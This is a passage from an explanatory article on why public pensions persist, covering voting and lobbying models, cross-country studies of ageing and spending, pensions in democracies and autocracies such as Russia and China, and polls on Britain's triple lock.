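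Tabellini's model predicts larger pensions where old people make up more of the population, because they cast more votes, and where wages are more unequal, because more workers gain from a flat benefit. He found both patterns in data from around 1980, though later studies give the effect of inequality much less support.

Critics have doubted that the coalition would hold. Low-paid workers get only a share of a benefit that goes mostly to the old, and well-paid workers could offer them cash or a tax cut to vote against pensions. Conde Ruiz and Galasso (1999), in *Positive Arithmetic of the Welfare State*, answer part of this objection with a model in which people vote on two programmes, one that redistributes within each generation and one that pays pensions. If there are enough old people and enough inequality, both programmes survive, with retirees and low-paid workers voting to keep the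 pension. This result depends on people voting on each programme separately, which prevents a bargain that would split the coalition.

The model also fits some countries better than others. Britain's basic pension is flat, but Germany, France and Italy tie pensions closely to past pay, which removes much of the gain for low-paid workers. Yet those three countries spend far more on pensions than the United States, whose formula favours low earners. Pensions in Tabellini's model depend on family ties and a formula that favours the poor. They lose their working-age votes if workers are indifferent to the old or have no elderly relatives, and they are vulnerable if wages become more equal.

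### Retirees as a pressure group

In all these models, votes decide policy. Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin focused instead on the effort that each side puts into politics. As Galasso and Profeta describe their theory, the old and the young compete for influence over policy, which takes time, and retirees have more time. Retirees also tend to care about one issue, while workers divide their attention between issues such as wages, schools and housing. The young resist only half-heartedly because they will be old themselves. Retirees can win this contest even as a small minority, as the Townsend clubs partly did in the 1930s, and even without elections. In a 1997 poll by *Fortune* magazine, Washington insiders ranked the American Association of Retired Persons as the most powerful lobby in the city.

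The theory also explains why many public pensions have penalised retirees who go on working, which Browning's and Tabellini's theories have trouble explaining. From 1939 to 1959 an American who earned a dollar more than a fairly low limit lost the whole benefit. It is hard to see why the old would accept this if they were simply the winners of a vote. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin suggest that the penalty helps the old as a group. Each retiree would like others to do the lobbying, and a rule that makes work unprofitable leaves them all with time for politics. The group loses little because older workers, in the model, are less productive and earn lower wages.

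This seems too clever as an account of how legislators thought. A simpler explanation is that governments in the Depression wanted older workers to retire and free up jobs. Free time also can't be enough, because unemployed people have plenty of it and have won much less. Retirees differ because their opponents expect to become retirees themselves, so the theory has to include people's expectation of growing old as well as the political strength of seniors.

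More fundamentally, a small group can usually win a subsidy when the cost to each payer is too small to notice, as with a tariff on sugar, but pension contributions are among the largest deductions from a worker's pay. Tabellini therefore doubts that lobbying could sustain pensions without the support of many workers. Lobbying may explain why pensions exist less well than it explains why they are somewhat larger than a majority would choose. The lobbying account would fail if payers organised as well as retirees do, or if older people came to divide their attention among as many issues as the young.

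### Two opposed effects of ageing

Population ageing makes the pension a worse investment, because fewer workers pay for each retiree, but it also makes the median voter older, which leaves him fewer years to pay. In the invented country, suppose the number of retirees per worker rises by half, so that the pension falls from 2.25 units a year to 1.5. The 52-year-old now pays 13 units and gets 30, or 2.3 for each unit he pays, down from 3.5. But if the median voter is now 57, he pays only 8 units for the same 30, or 3.8 for each unit. The pension is now a much worse deal for a worker of any given age, but a slightly better one for the median voter.

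Galasso and Profeta (2004), in *Lessons for an ageing society*, estimated how ageing would affect the return on pensions and the age of the median voter in six countries. They modelled people of every age from 18 to 95, using national figures for survival, wages, turnout and retirement, and let the median voter choose the contribution rate. Then they replaced the figures for 2000 with forecasts for 2050. The average return on a pay-as-you-go pension is roughly workforce growth plus productivity growth. On their assumptions, this return would fall in Italy from about 2.6% a year to 0.3%, while the age of the median voter would rise from 44 to 56.

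In the table, contribution rates are percentages of pay. The replacement rate is the pension as a percentage of the last wage.

| | Median voter's age, 2000 and 2050 | Contribution rate, 2000 | Change from returns and longer lives | Change from older median voter | Contribution rate, 2050 | Replacement rate, 2000 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47, 56 | 22.4 | +1.4 | +7.5 | 31.3 | 49, 42 |
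| Germany | 46, 55 | 23.8 | −8.8 | +22.7 | 37.7 | 68, 55 |
| Italy | 44, 56 | 38.0 | −1.5 | +13.5 | 50.0 | 74, 56 |
| Spain | 44, 57 | 21.3 | −12.7 | +36.9 | 45.5 | 68, 65 |
| United Kingdom | 45, 53 | 14.5 | +4.3 | +14.4 | 33.2 | 76, 95 |
| United States | 47, 53 | 9.7 | +6.0 | +5.9 | 21.6 | 42, 56 |

An older median voter raises contributions in every country, more than offsetting any reduction from lower returns. In France, Britain and the United States, the economic effect also raises contributions, because those populations age more slowly and voters who expect to live longer want more income for old age. In the four continental countries, the average retiree gets a smaller share of his old wage even though contributions rise. When Galasso and Profeta let people work less in response to higher taxes, the predicted contribution rate for 2050 drops to 46% in Italy and 38% in Spain but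 rises to 39% in France.

These figures deserve caution. Galasso and Profeta adjusted their voters' patience and attitude to risk until the median voter chose the contribution rate that each country had in the 1990s. They therefore assume that median voters set pension policy, and the simulations cannot test whether they do. For the United States, in the version in which people choose how much to work, the fit required voters who value next year's well-being about a third more than this year's, which is hard to believe. The simulations also compare one settled state with another and leave out the decades of politics in between. The predicted increase has not yet happened in the United States, where the payroll tax for Social Security is 12.4%, as it was in 2000. The prediction relies on older people's votes, and it would fail if parties, unions or workers who can leave the country had more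 influence than the median voter.

If Italians retired at 65 instead of 58, the contribution rate in 2050 would be 38% instead of 50%, with the same 74% replacement rate. To see whether voters would accept later retirement, *Postponing retirement* (Galasso 2008) models separate votes on the contribution rate and the retirement age in France, Italy, Britain and the United States. By 2050 the retirement age rises in all four countries, and the contribution rate rises in all but Italy. People choose to retire later mainly because ageing makes them poorer over their lifetimes, since their contributions buy less, and poorer people choose to work longer. Smaller pensions also make retiring less attractive.

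Wigger (2025), in *Why the Statutory Retirement Age Is Too Low in a Democracy*, is less hopeful. A rise in contributions hurts a 20-year-old more than a 40-year-old, who has fewer years left to pay, so older workers side with retirees. Raising the retirement age by six months makes both work the same six extra months. Reforms exempt existing pensioners, a practice called grandfathering, and the extra contributions raise their pensions. Workers of all ages therefore oppose retirees on this question, and a working majority sets the age too low because it ignores what retirees would gain. Wigger calculates that everyone could benefit from a higher age if pensioners compensated workers for the extra time. He assumes that all workers earn the same and, like Browning, that voters expect the new age to last for the rest of their lives. France's suspension of its 2023 reform fits his account, while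 the increases that Italy has legislated fit Galasso's forecast better.

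## Spending comparisons: older electorates and autocracies

Browning's argument implies that pensions should become more generous as voters grow older. Rich democracies provide plenty of evidence, because their median voter aged about three times as fast after 1990 as in the previous thirty years. If votes keep pensions in place, countries without free elections should also spend less on them.

### Ageing and the average pension

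Researchers usually follow a group of countries over several decades and ask whether pensions changed more where the population aged more. They measure pension spending as a share of GDP and per older person, which is closer to how generous benefits are.

The political scientists Tepe and Vanhuysse studied 18 OECD countries from 1980 to 2002. As populations aged, total spending rose, but the average retiree's pension stagnated or shrank. Spending also varied considerably with the type of welfare state, and from the late 1980s governments became more concerned with saving money. They later found that ageing countries postponed large cuts in generosity but brought medium-sized cuts forward. They think ageing works as an alarm that makes policymakers anticipate losses.

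Hollanders and Koster (2011), in *The Graying of the Median Voter*, collected figures for 30 OECD countries at five-year intervals from 1980 to 2005, but gaps in the data left 109 observations from 21 countries. They compared each country with its own past, so lasting national differences could not distort the result. They also controlled for changes that affected all countries in the same year, and for unemployment, income per head, interest rates, union membership and the type of government. They used the median age of the whole population in place of the median voter's age, which is higher but changes for much the same reasons.

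The table shows their estimates of how pensions change as a country ages. An asterisk marks estimates that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Change in the population | Pension spending, points of GDP | Pension spending per person over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of median age | +0.13 | −5%* |
| One more year of median age, ignoring changes common to all countries | +0.26* | −1% |
| One more person over 64 per 100 people aged 15 to 64 | +0.20* | −0.5% |

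None of these estimates suggests that older electorates win more generous pensions. Spending also rises by less with each extra older person than it would if generosity had stayed the same. The average country in the sample spent 6.2% of GDP on pensions and had about 22 people over 64 per 100 of working age. At the same generosity, one more older person per 100 of working age would have added about 0.29 percentage points of GDP, but Hollanders and Koster estimate 0.20. By this rough calculation, spending rose by around 70% of what unchanged pensions would have cost, although the margin of error extends almost to the full amount.

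Two years later, Hollanders and Koster (2013), in *Aging and the Politics of the Welfare State*, extended the data to 2010. The median age again had no clear effect on spending, and this time it had none on generosity either, in the main calculation or in four variations of it. The abstract reports that a higher dependency ratio makes pensions more generous, but the results table shows the opposite, and the estimate loses statistical significance in all four variations. The dependency ratio result is therefore not reliable evidence in either direction.

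Both versions of the study do find a link between union membership and pension spending. In the 2013 version, a ten-point fall in the percentage of workers in unions goes with a fall in pension spending of about 0.4 percentage points of GDP. In many countries most union members are still working, so this fits the idea that retirees depend on working-age allies. It might also reflect a general weakening of the left, although Hollanders and Koster found no clear effect from left-wing parties being in government.

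Older studies disagree about how much an older electorate raises pension spending, but largely agree about its effect on generosity. Breyer and Craig found that in 20 countries between 1960 and 1990, an extra year of median age added 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of GDP to pension spending but did not clearly raise the average retiree's pension.

Razin, Sadka and Swagel claimed that ageing shrinks the welfare state. In the United States and western Europe, they found that a higher dependency ratio went with lower taxes on labour and less generous transfers. A possible reason is that the median voter still works, and more dependants make each transfer cost him more. Critics objected that the transfers in the study included unemployment benefits. Shelton repeated the analysis, counting only people over 64 as dependants. Ageing then raised transfers per head in one version of his calculation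 and had no clear effect in a fuller one. In *Demographic change and social expenditure*, Szymańska studied 36 OECD countries from 1999 to 2022 and found that ageing is a key determinant of social spending. The result was most reliable when she measured ageing by the dependency ratio, as one would expect if the number of retirees causes most of the increase.

### Protected budgets and smaller pensions

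Tim Vlandas, a political scientist at Oxford, gives older voters a much larger role in *Aging Advanced Capitalist Democracies*, which uses data on 21 democracies since the 1960s to link ageing to slower economic growth. He argues that older voters care more than others about pensions and less about childcare and schools, and that they are less likely to punish a government for unemployment or low growth. In his account, governments therefore protect the growing share of the budget that goes to pensions and neglect public investment, which reduces growth. To test whether ageing causes the slower growth, he uses several statistical methods, including one that relies only on the part of ageing that economic conditions are unlikely to have influenced.

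Vlandas and Abel Bojar examined 65 elections in more than 25 countries since 2000 and found that pensioners were less likely to vote for a government that had presided over high inflation, but that high unemployment did not affect their vote. In *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, Vlandas cites research showing that American states and school districts with more elderly residents spend less on education. Across the OECD, higher spending on the old goes with lower spending on childcare and schools, especially in countries where family policy is not well established.

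He uses Britain as an example. Its governments invested little and growth was disappointing, but they kept the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by price growth, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Nearly 70% of voters over 70 chose the governing Conservatives in 2019, while 56% of those aged 18 to 24 voted Labour. A response in The Political Quarterly calls the British evidence "rather mixed" and points out that the prosperity of today's pensioners is a political achievement.

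Vlandas's findings are compatible with those of Hollanders and Koster. If retirees increase from 20% to 30% of the population while the average pension falls from 40% to 32% of GDP per head, pension spending rises from 8% to 9.6% of GDP. Pensions are less generous, but a government that can't raise taxes or borrow must still take the extra 1.6 points of GDP from other spending, perhaps on schools or roads. Vlandas accepts that spending can rise in this way while generosity falls.

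Researchers disagree about why pensions take money from other budgets. Vlandas attributes it to older people's voting power. But pension formulas are written into law and apply until parliament changes them, while governments set many school and investment budgets every year. Spending would therefore shift towards older people even if they never voted. Separating the two explanations would require countries where the number of retirees grew but their voting power did not, and no democracy meets that condition.

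The decline in generosity doesn't show that older voters are weak, because the cuts might have been deeper without them. In Galasso and Profeta's simulations, the median voter has complete control, yet the pension still falls as a share of the last wage in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Breyer and Stolte's model gives the retired all the political power, but ageing still leads to higher contributions and smaller pensions, because workers respond to higher taxes by working less and the retired have to take this into account. The spending data count against the simplest version of Browning's theory, in which a single vote settles pension policy permanently, but they don't rule out these later models.

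The measurements are also fairly crude. Hollanders and Koster divided all pension spending by the number of people over 64 because they had no count of retirees. When a government stops people retiring at 60, that figure falls although nobody over 64 has lost anything. Averages also hide differences between current and new retirees. And because populations age slowly and in nearly every country at once, the effect of ageing is hard to separate from other changes over the same decades.

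Even a strong positive result would be hard to interpret. An older population has more retirees who vote, but it also has more workers who will soon retire and more middle-aged people with elderly parents. Explanations based on senior votes, people's expectations of their own old age, and family ties would all predict larger pensions, so comparisons among democracies can't separate them. Countries without free elections offer a more useful comparison because votes have much less power there.

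### Democracies and dictatorships from 1960 to 1990

Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, whose pressure-group theory does not rely on voting, expected little difference between democracies and dictatorships. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) tested this on 90 countries, using averages for 1960 to 1990. It scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether the country chose its leaders in competitive elections and on its rules for political participation. Twenty-two countries were fully democratic throughout the period and 17 were not democratic at all.

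Before any adjustment, full democracies spent 3.7 percentage points of GDP more on public pensions than complete autocracies. Much of this gap was between Europe and the rest of the world, and controlling for continent cut it to about 1.6 points. Democracies were also richer and had more old people. Once Mulligan and his co-authors controlled for income per head and the share of people over 65, the gap became much smaller or slightly negative.

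They also checked whether the elderly share of the population affected spending more in democracies, as it should if retirees gain power by voting. An extra percentage point of elderly people raised spending by practically the same amount in democracies and non-democracies. This may be the most damaging result for a theory based on senior votes, since it concerns how a system responds to ageing as well as how much it spends. The data also did not support Tabellini's theory of a coalition between retirees and low-paid workers, because more unequal countries did not have larger pensions, whether or not they were democracies.

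Democracies adopted pension laws 35 years earlier on average, but after the same adjustments the difference was about eight years and could have been due to chance. Cutler and Johnson found that, among 17 high-income countries, those with a powerful unelected ruler adopted social security slightly earlier. Bismarck's Germany is the most famous example but was not unusual.

Peter Lindert, an economic historian, had reached a similar conclusion for 1880 to 1930. About half of the 21 countries he studied were democracies, and the typical non-democracy spent about 0.3 percentage points of GDP more on pensions than the typical democracy with a population of similar age and income. But among the democracies, those with higher turnout spent more. Voting may therefore affect how much a democracy spends on pensions, even if dictatorships spend a similar amount for other reasons.

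*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) extended the comparison to 142 countries and a wider range of policies, and also controlled for communist rule. Democracies spent slightly less on pensions and slightly more on other social programmes, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clear differences were in policies that help a ruler stay in office. Dictatorships spent 3.4 percentage points of GDP more on their armies, collected more revenue, and were more likely to use the death penalty and restrict civil liberties. Mulligan and his co-authors conclude that dictators suppress rivals but otherwise face much the same pressures over economic and social policy as elected leaders.

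The comparison has several weaknesses. The pension figures leave out military pensions, which may be larger in dictatorships, so the study may understate what dictators spend. Dictators also have reason to publish flattering statistics, and data from their countries are generally worse. More importantly, few autocracies between 1960 and 1990 were both rich and old. On average, only 6% of people in the 90 countries were over 65. Pensions cost a dictator little when so few people are old, so these data can't show whether an autocracy would keep paying them if a quarter of its people were retired.

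Autocracies may also have copied programmes that democracies invented, in which case elections could explain pensions in both. Mulligan and his co-authors found little sign that countries follow their neighbours, but a government can just as easily copy a distant country. They also studied countries that changed regime, including Spain, Portugal, Greece and Chile, and found that very different political histories can lead to the same pension policy. In *Social Spending and Democracy*, Mulligan and Gil examined South America more closely because wealth and democracy are less closely correlated there than elsewhere, which makes their effects easier to separate.

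### Pensions for loyal groups

Total spending doesn't show who receives the money. The political scientists Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen argue that autocrats use pensions to keep the loyalty of the groups they depend on, such as soldiers, civil servants and workers in important industries. These groups have little reason to believe a dictator who promises them cash bonuses or a share of the country's wealth, because he can break the promise once he is no longer in danger. A pension is a more believable promise because the scheme has its own law, offices and contribution records, and ending it would anger everyone who has paid in. People who expect a pension in twenty years also have a reason to want the regime to last that long.

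If this is right, autocracies should have pension schemes that favour particular groups, and regimes with such schemes should survive longer. Knutsen and Rasmussen tested this with records of welfare laws in well over a hundred countries, some going back to the nineteenth century. They found that autocratic regimes with old-age pensions were less likely to break down.

It is hard to tell whether pensions help autocracies survive, because strong regimes are also better able to set up a pension system. They have tax collectors and officials, and can reasonably expect to be in power when the payments fall due. Researchers can control for income and for institutions such as a ruling party, but they can't easily measure how secure a dictator feels when he signs a pension law. Pensions can also fail to win political support, as when the socialists gained votes after Bismarck's reforms, though the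 German scheme outlived the empire.

In this account, it still matters without free elections that people expect to grow old themselves and that the law protects pensions. The law works because the ruler would lose by breaking it, whether or not a court would enforce it, but it protects only people whose loyalty the ruler needs.

### Russia raises the pension age

Russia is an example of an autocracy cutting back promised pensions. On 14 June 2018, the opening day of the football World Cup, the government announced that it would raise the Soviet-era pension age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Vladimir Putin had said in 2005 that the pension age would not rise while he was president. Opponents said that many men would die before drawing a pension, because male life expectancy at birth was about 67. Men who had already reached 60, however, could expect to live considerably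 longer than that.

Polls found that around nine in ten Russians opposed the plan. Trade unions, the Communist Party and supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny held rallies in dozens of cities, and a union petition collected more than two million signatures. According to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, Putin's approval rating fell from 79% in May to 65% in June and stayed in the sixties for the following year. The pension plan was probably the main reason, but the government also announced a value-added tax increase on the same day, and the surge of support after the 2014 annexation of Crimea might have faded anyway.

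In a televised address at the end of August, Putin defended the reform and softened it. Women's pension age would rise to 60, mothers of three or more children could retire earlier, and employers would face penalties for dismissing workers close to retirement. In regional elections that autumn, the ruling party's candidates lost the governorships of Khabarovsk, Vladimir and Khakassia, which was rare. Putin signed the law on 3 October, less than four months after the announcement. The pension age has been rising in steps since then and will continue to do so until 2028.

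People who already drew a pension lost nothing. The government promised them increases above inflation, paid for partly by the savings from later retirement. Most of those who lost were still working and had expected to retire soon, so the protests are better evidence that workers defend pensions they expect to draw themselves than that the old hold political power. Retirees had protested too, in 2005, when the government replaced free public transport and other benefits in kind with cash payments. They blocked roads in several cities, and the government raised pensions and restored some of the benefits.

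Russia held elections in 2018, though the state controlled who could stand and what most voters saw on television. The government had some reason to worry about votes, and the regional defeats must have been unwelcome. Putin did not need to win a competitive election to keep his job, but he still gave way on women's pension age while keeping most of the reform. France, where governments face competitive elections, has suspended part of a smaller increase. One pair of countries is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that autocrats care about popular anger and can tolerate more of it than democratic governments can.

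### China's three pension systems

China holds no competitive national elections, and its pensions vary widely by group. In the early 2020s, retired civil servants received an average of around 6,000 yuan a month, retired company employees around 3,000, and pensioners in the scheme for rural and non-employed residents around 200. More than 170 million people, mostly in the countryside, draw the smallest of these pensions. The central government's minimum for them was 143 yuan a month in 2025, or about 20 dollars.

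Some of the gap reflects contributions. Company employees pay 8% of their wages and their employers pay about 16%, while many rural residents pay a few hundred yuan a year or less. Earned entitlement could justify a large difference between those two groups, but it does not explain the civil servants' advantage, because most of them paid no contributions before a reform in 2014 and 2015 and still received the largest pensions. That advantage is closer to what Knutsen and Rasmussen would expect, since the Communist Party can't govern without its officials.

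Retired factory workers in China have also shown that they can cause trouble. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, when failing state firms stopped paying pensions, former employees blocked roads and railways in several industrial cities. The central government provided money to pay the arrears. In 2023, thousands of retirees in Wuhan protested against cuts to their medical benefits. Old people in villages are more scattered and have no former employer to confront. Until 2009, most had no state pension and relied on their land and their children.

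The government created a rural pension that year without any electoral pressure. People who were already 60 could draw the basic amount without having contributed, but at first only if their adult children joined the scheme and paid in. The rule used family ties to bring younger people into the system and build support for the pension. The basic amount was so small that it could only supplement what children provided.

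China's retirement ages were among the lowest in the world, at 60 for men, 55 for women in office jobs and 50 for women in manual jobs. The Communist Party announced in 2013 that it would raise them, then delayed for more than a decade, probably because the change was very unpopular. In September 2024 the standing committee of the national legislature approved the increase within days of considering a draft. The ages began rising in January 2025 and over 15 years will reach 63 for men, 58 for women in office jobs and 55 for women in manual jobs. Workers will eventually need 20 years of contributions instead of 15 to qualify for a pension. They can retire up to three years early, but not before the previous retirement age for their group.

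The increase in China's retirement age is gradual and affects only people who are still working. Retirees keep their pensions, and rural residents still become eligible at 60. Democracies often make the same choices, but China's final decision took days and faced no organised opposition. The long delay beforehand shows that the leadership was in no hurry to test public opinion. China will also provide evidence where Mulligan's data are weak. About 22% of its people were 60 or older at the end of 2024, and that share is rising quickly, so it may be the first large autocracy to pay for a very old population.

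### Who receives pensions without free elections

Competitive elections seem to explain very little of the difference in pension spending between countries. The raw gap of 3.7 points of GDP between democracies and autocracies largely disappears among countries of similar age and income, and a larger elderly population raises spending just as much under autocracy. Most autocracies had young populations in the period studied, so this conclusion is weaker for societies as old as today's Japan or Italy. Still, it is hard to argue that pensions exist mainly because retirees can vote, since governments that don't depend on their votes spend similar amounts.

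Elections probably matter more for who receives pensions than for how much is spent. Autocracies tend to give the least to farmers, informal workers and others whose work or loyalty the regime doesn't need. Democracies have excluded such people too. The American Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and Congress didn't cover most of them until the 1950s. Mulligan and his co-authors found that countries with more agriculture spent less on pensions regardless of regime, partly because farm workers are hard to enrol and tax.

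Brazil's rural pensions became more generous after the country returned to civilian rule. The military regime extended pensions to the countryside in 1971, paying half the minimum wage from age 65 to only one person per household. The 1988 constitution, written under civilian rule, raised the payment to the full minimum wage, lowered the age to 60 for men and 55 for women, and allowed wives to claim in their own right.

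## Opinion surveys: what young and working-age people say

In Browning's model, the youngest workers have good reason to object to pensions. But pollsters have found that few young people want pensions cut and many have no opinion. The wording of a question can also shift the results by twenty percentage points or more.

### Unaffordable and too small

Around the end of 2025, the polling company YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Britain and the United States about their state pensions. Most French, German, Spanish and Italian respondents think their system is already unaffordable (Trindade Pereira 2026, *Do Europeans believe their pensions will still exist when they retire?*). Two-thirds of the French, Germans and Spaniards expect it to be unaffordable when people now in their thirties and forties retire. In Britain 52% expect this, 19% do not and 29% don't know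 (O'Donnell 2026, *State pension 'unaffordable' for future retirees but Britons refuse reform*). Yet majorities in all seven countries also think the pension is not generous enough (YouGov, *Europeans and Americans say state pension systems are unaffordable*).

Respondents disliked the main ways of balancing a pay-as-you-go system. Higher taxes on working-age people and lower payments to all pensioners were among the least popular options, and a higher retirement age also had little support. Italy was the only one of the five EU countries where respondents favoured reducing or removing the pension of retirees on high incomes. The most popular ideas were helping older workers stay in their jobs and requiring working-age people to save more in a private or workplace pension. Compulsory saving also costs workers money, but it gives them a pension claim in their own name.

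Allianz's *Pension Reform Survey 2026* (2026) reports similar answers from more than 8,000 people in eight countries. In most of these countries, over 80% saw a need for reform, and few accepted higher taxes or contributions. Confidence that the government could carry out the reforms ranged from 36% in Italy to 66% in the United States. Allianz sells private pensions, so it stands to gain from doubts about public ones, but YouGov's results are similar.

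People can think a pension is both too small to live on and too expensive for a shrinking workforce without contradicting themselves. But if they also reject every remedy that costs somebody money, they give a government little guidance beyond leaving pensions alone.

### Spending on the old, by age of respondent

In May 2024 YouGov asked 2,054 British adults whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on people aged 65 and over, and asked the same about people aged 18 to 39. The table draws on *Intergenerational inequality and the future of the social contract* by ILC-UK, a think tank that studies longevity.

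| Percentage of each age group | 18–24 | 25–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spends too little on the old | 28 | 43 | 60 | 71 |
| Government spends too much on the old | 13 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Don't know about spending on the old | 38 | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| Government spends too little on the young | 65 | 55 | 34 | 28 |
| Support for the old will have fallen by the time today's young retire | 47 | 55 | 60 | 53 |

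Support for spending on the old rises steeply with age, but even among 18- to 24-year-olds, twice as many say too little is spent as say too much is. Among those aged 25 to 49, who pay a large share of the taxes, the ratio is nearly four to one. A belief that the old are badly off doesn't explain young people's support, since in the same survey 58% of 18- to 24-year-olds said older generations have a disproportionate share of the country's wealth, against 25% of people over 65.

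The last row bears on the idea that people support pensions because they expect to draw one. Among 25- to 49-year-olds, 55% expect the old to get less support in future and only 11% think the government overspends on them now. So at least 44% expect support to fall but do not say that today's retirees get too much. The table can't show whether these doubters are less supportive than other people their age, but it does show that so many people support the spending while doubting the future system that confidence in that system can't be a condition of support. The question covered all government spending on older people, including health care, so views on pensions alone may differ slightly.

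The age gap is smaller in some countries and reversed in a few. Busemeyer, Goerres and Weschle, in *Attitudes towards redistributive spending in an era of demographic ageing*, used a 1996 survey of about 18,500 people in 13 countries, treating East and West Germany separately. For each group, they subtracted the percentage wanting less pension spending from the percentage wanting more. This difference averaged 11 points higher among retired people than among everyone else.

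Compared with working people aged 30 to 59 of the same sex, education and income, retirees were 11 percentage points more likely to want higher pension spending in France and 16 points more likely in East Germany. In Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States they were 6 to 13 points less likely to want it. The gap between retirees and workers averaged 6 points, ignoring its direction, while the gap between people on fairly high and fairly low incomes averaged 7. Workers under 30 gave much the same answers as middle-aged workers, and only young people still in education were clearly less keen on higher spending. Income therefore divided opinion on pensions at least as much as age did.

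Findings from other research also vary. *Greying the Budget*, a study of 34 countries in Europe and Central Asia, found that older people are more likely to want higher pension spending and less likely to want more spending on education. But Busemeyer and Lober, in *Between Solidarity and Self-Interest*, describe the evidence for an age divide over the welfare state as mixed. Wu and Chou (2021), in *Intergenerational Conflict or Solidarity in Hong Kong?*, found that older people in Hong Kong viewed welfare spending negatively, especially spending on the poor, while younger people tended to want more of it. The paper also cites a Norwegian study in which 77% of the youngest respondents supported care for the elderly.

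### Questions that mention a cost

Respondents can tell a pollster that the government spends too little without giving anything up. To correct for this, the 1996 survey reminded people that "much more" spending might require a tax increase. The reminder was weak because it applied only to the answer "much more", which Busemeyer and his colleagues counted together with "more".

YouGov's *There are huge generational differences between young and old on fairness* shows the effect of a more specific cost. In August 2021 YouGov described the triple lock, Britain's rule for yearly pension increases, and asked whether to keep it. People aged 18 to 29 said yes by 53% to 12%. The pandemic had put many low-paid people out of work, which raised the average wage of those still employed, so the rule implied a pension increase of about 8%. YouGov then asked whether it would be fair to raise pensions when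 average earnings were falling. Only about a quarter of people under 40 thought so, compared with nearly two-thirds of those aged 60 and over.

YouGov then asked people to choose between keeping the triple lock in those circumstances and giving pensioners a smaller increase that year. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, support for the triple lock fell from 53% to 30%, while 23% preferred the smaller increase and nearly half chose neither. Across YouGov's scenarios, about a third of the young people who called an increase unfair still wanted to keep the triple lock.

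Young people were more open to a freeze than to a cut. Among people under 50, more than four in ten said there could be a case for sometimes freezing the state pension, and among 18- to 29-year-olds, twice as many said this as ruled it out. Working-age people mostly agreed with retirees that the government should never cut the pension. Retirees were firmer, with 91% ruling out any cut and 71% ruling out a freeze. The distinction matters because a freeze during a few years of inflation also reduces what a pension buys.

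A YouGov experiment in May 2026 tested how far the answers depend on the alternative on offer. Overall, 66% of Britons supported keeping the triple lock and 14% opposed it. But when YouGov asked a separate group about "changing" it, without saying how, only 37% were against. Other groups judged particular changes:

| Proposed yearly increase | Support, % | Oppose, % |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of earnings, prices or 5% | 47 | 25 |
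| Higher of prices or 2.5% | 35 | 30 |
| Higher of earnings or prices | 33 | 30 |
| Higher of earnings or 2.5% | 29 | 34 |
| Prices only | 27 | 40 |
| Earnings only | 22 | 40 |
| 2.5% only | 23 | 45 |

The public splits almost evenly on dropping one of the triple lock's three guarantees, so many people who say "keep it" would probably accept a slightly smaller promise. The most popular change was to raise the 2.5% minimum to 5%, but the question did not mention the cost. Naming a use for the savings can also increase support for changing the triple lock. In 2026, 48% of Britons supported and 28% opposed changing it to pay for a care service, according to YouGov's *Britons support changing triple lock to fund care service*.

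*Older Americans Overwhelmingly Favor Higher Taxes on the Young* (Bolt 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, reports an American poll in which most older people backed higher taxes on the young to protect their retirement benefits. This fits theories of senior self-interest, but it is poor evidence of how much older people would give up themselves. The British questions have a similar weakness, because none of them asked workers to accept a stated rise in their own tax.

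### Age, birth year and "don't know"

Young people differ from their elders mainly in being less likely to have a view on pensions, though pollsters often report this as lower support. In the 2024 survey, the share saying the government spends too little on the old was 43 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 76% and 45%, a gap of about 30 points. Leaving out the undecided raises both the share of the youngest who say "too little" and the share who say "too much", the latter from 13% to about a fifth.

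In YouGov's 2021 questions about the triple lock, between 31% and 49% of young people answered "don't know", depending on the question. This may help pensions survive, even though these people don't count as supporters. People without an opinion do not organise against a tax, and a government that wants to cut pensions can't rely on their votes. Their indifference could end quickly if a party gave them a reason to care.

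A single survey also can't separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. If support grows as people age, today's sceptical 25-year-olds will come to defend pensions around the time they make up most of the electorate. If they are sceptical because they grew up with high rents and an ageing population, they may stay that way, and support will fall as older generations die. Busemeyer and his colleagues make this point about their own study, which questioned each person only once. Nearly all the retired Americans who were unenthusiastic about pension spending in 1996 had started work before the 1960s, and the data don't show whether their views came from age or from that history. Researchers can separate the two only by asking the same question for years and tracking the answers of people born in the same years.

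### Young people's support from 2021 to 2026

Several recent British polls suggest that the young have turned against the triple lock. Most come from companies that sell private pensions and investments. The pollster Opinium questioned 2,000 adults for the insurer Canada Life in July 2021, according to Canada Life's *Almost half of UK adults support triple lock promise* (2021); MoneyAge's *46% of UK adults support pension triple lock promise* covers the same survey. Venkataraman's *Liz Truss-backed state pension triple lock supported by 55%* reports a later Canada Life survey. Professional Paraplanner's *Future sustainability of triple lock divides generations* (2025) summarises one by the pension provider PensionBee. Selby's *New research explains why politicians just can’t quit the state pension triple-lock* (2026) reports one for the investment platform AJ Bell, in which Opinium asked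 2,000 adults whether to make the lock permanent.

| Date | Commissioned by | Position that respondents backed | Youngest group | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Canada Life | Keep it as it is, with smaller guarantees as alternatives | 34% (under 50) | 46% |
| August 2021 | YouGov | Keep it | 53% (18–29) | 68% |
| 2022 | Canada Life | Keep it | 33% (18–34) | 55% |
| October 2025 | PensionBee | Keep it, with caps and income limits as alternatives | 21% (18–24) | 48% |
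| March 2026 | AJ Bell | Make it permanent | 14% (18–29) | 38% |
| May 2026 | YouGov | Keep it | 44% (18–34) | 66% |

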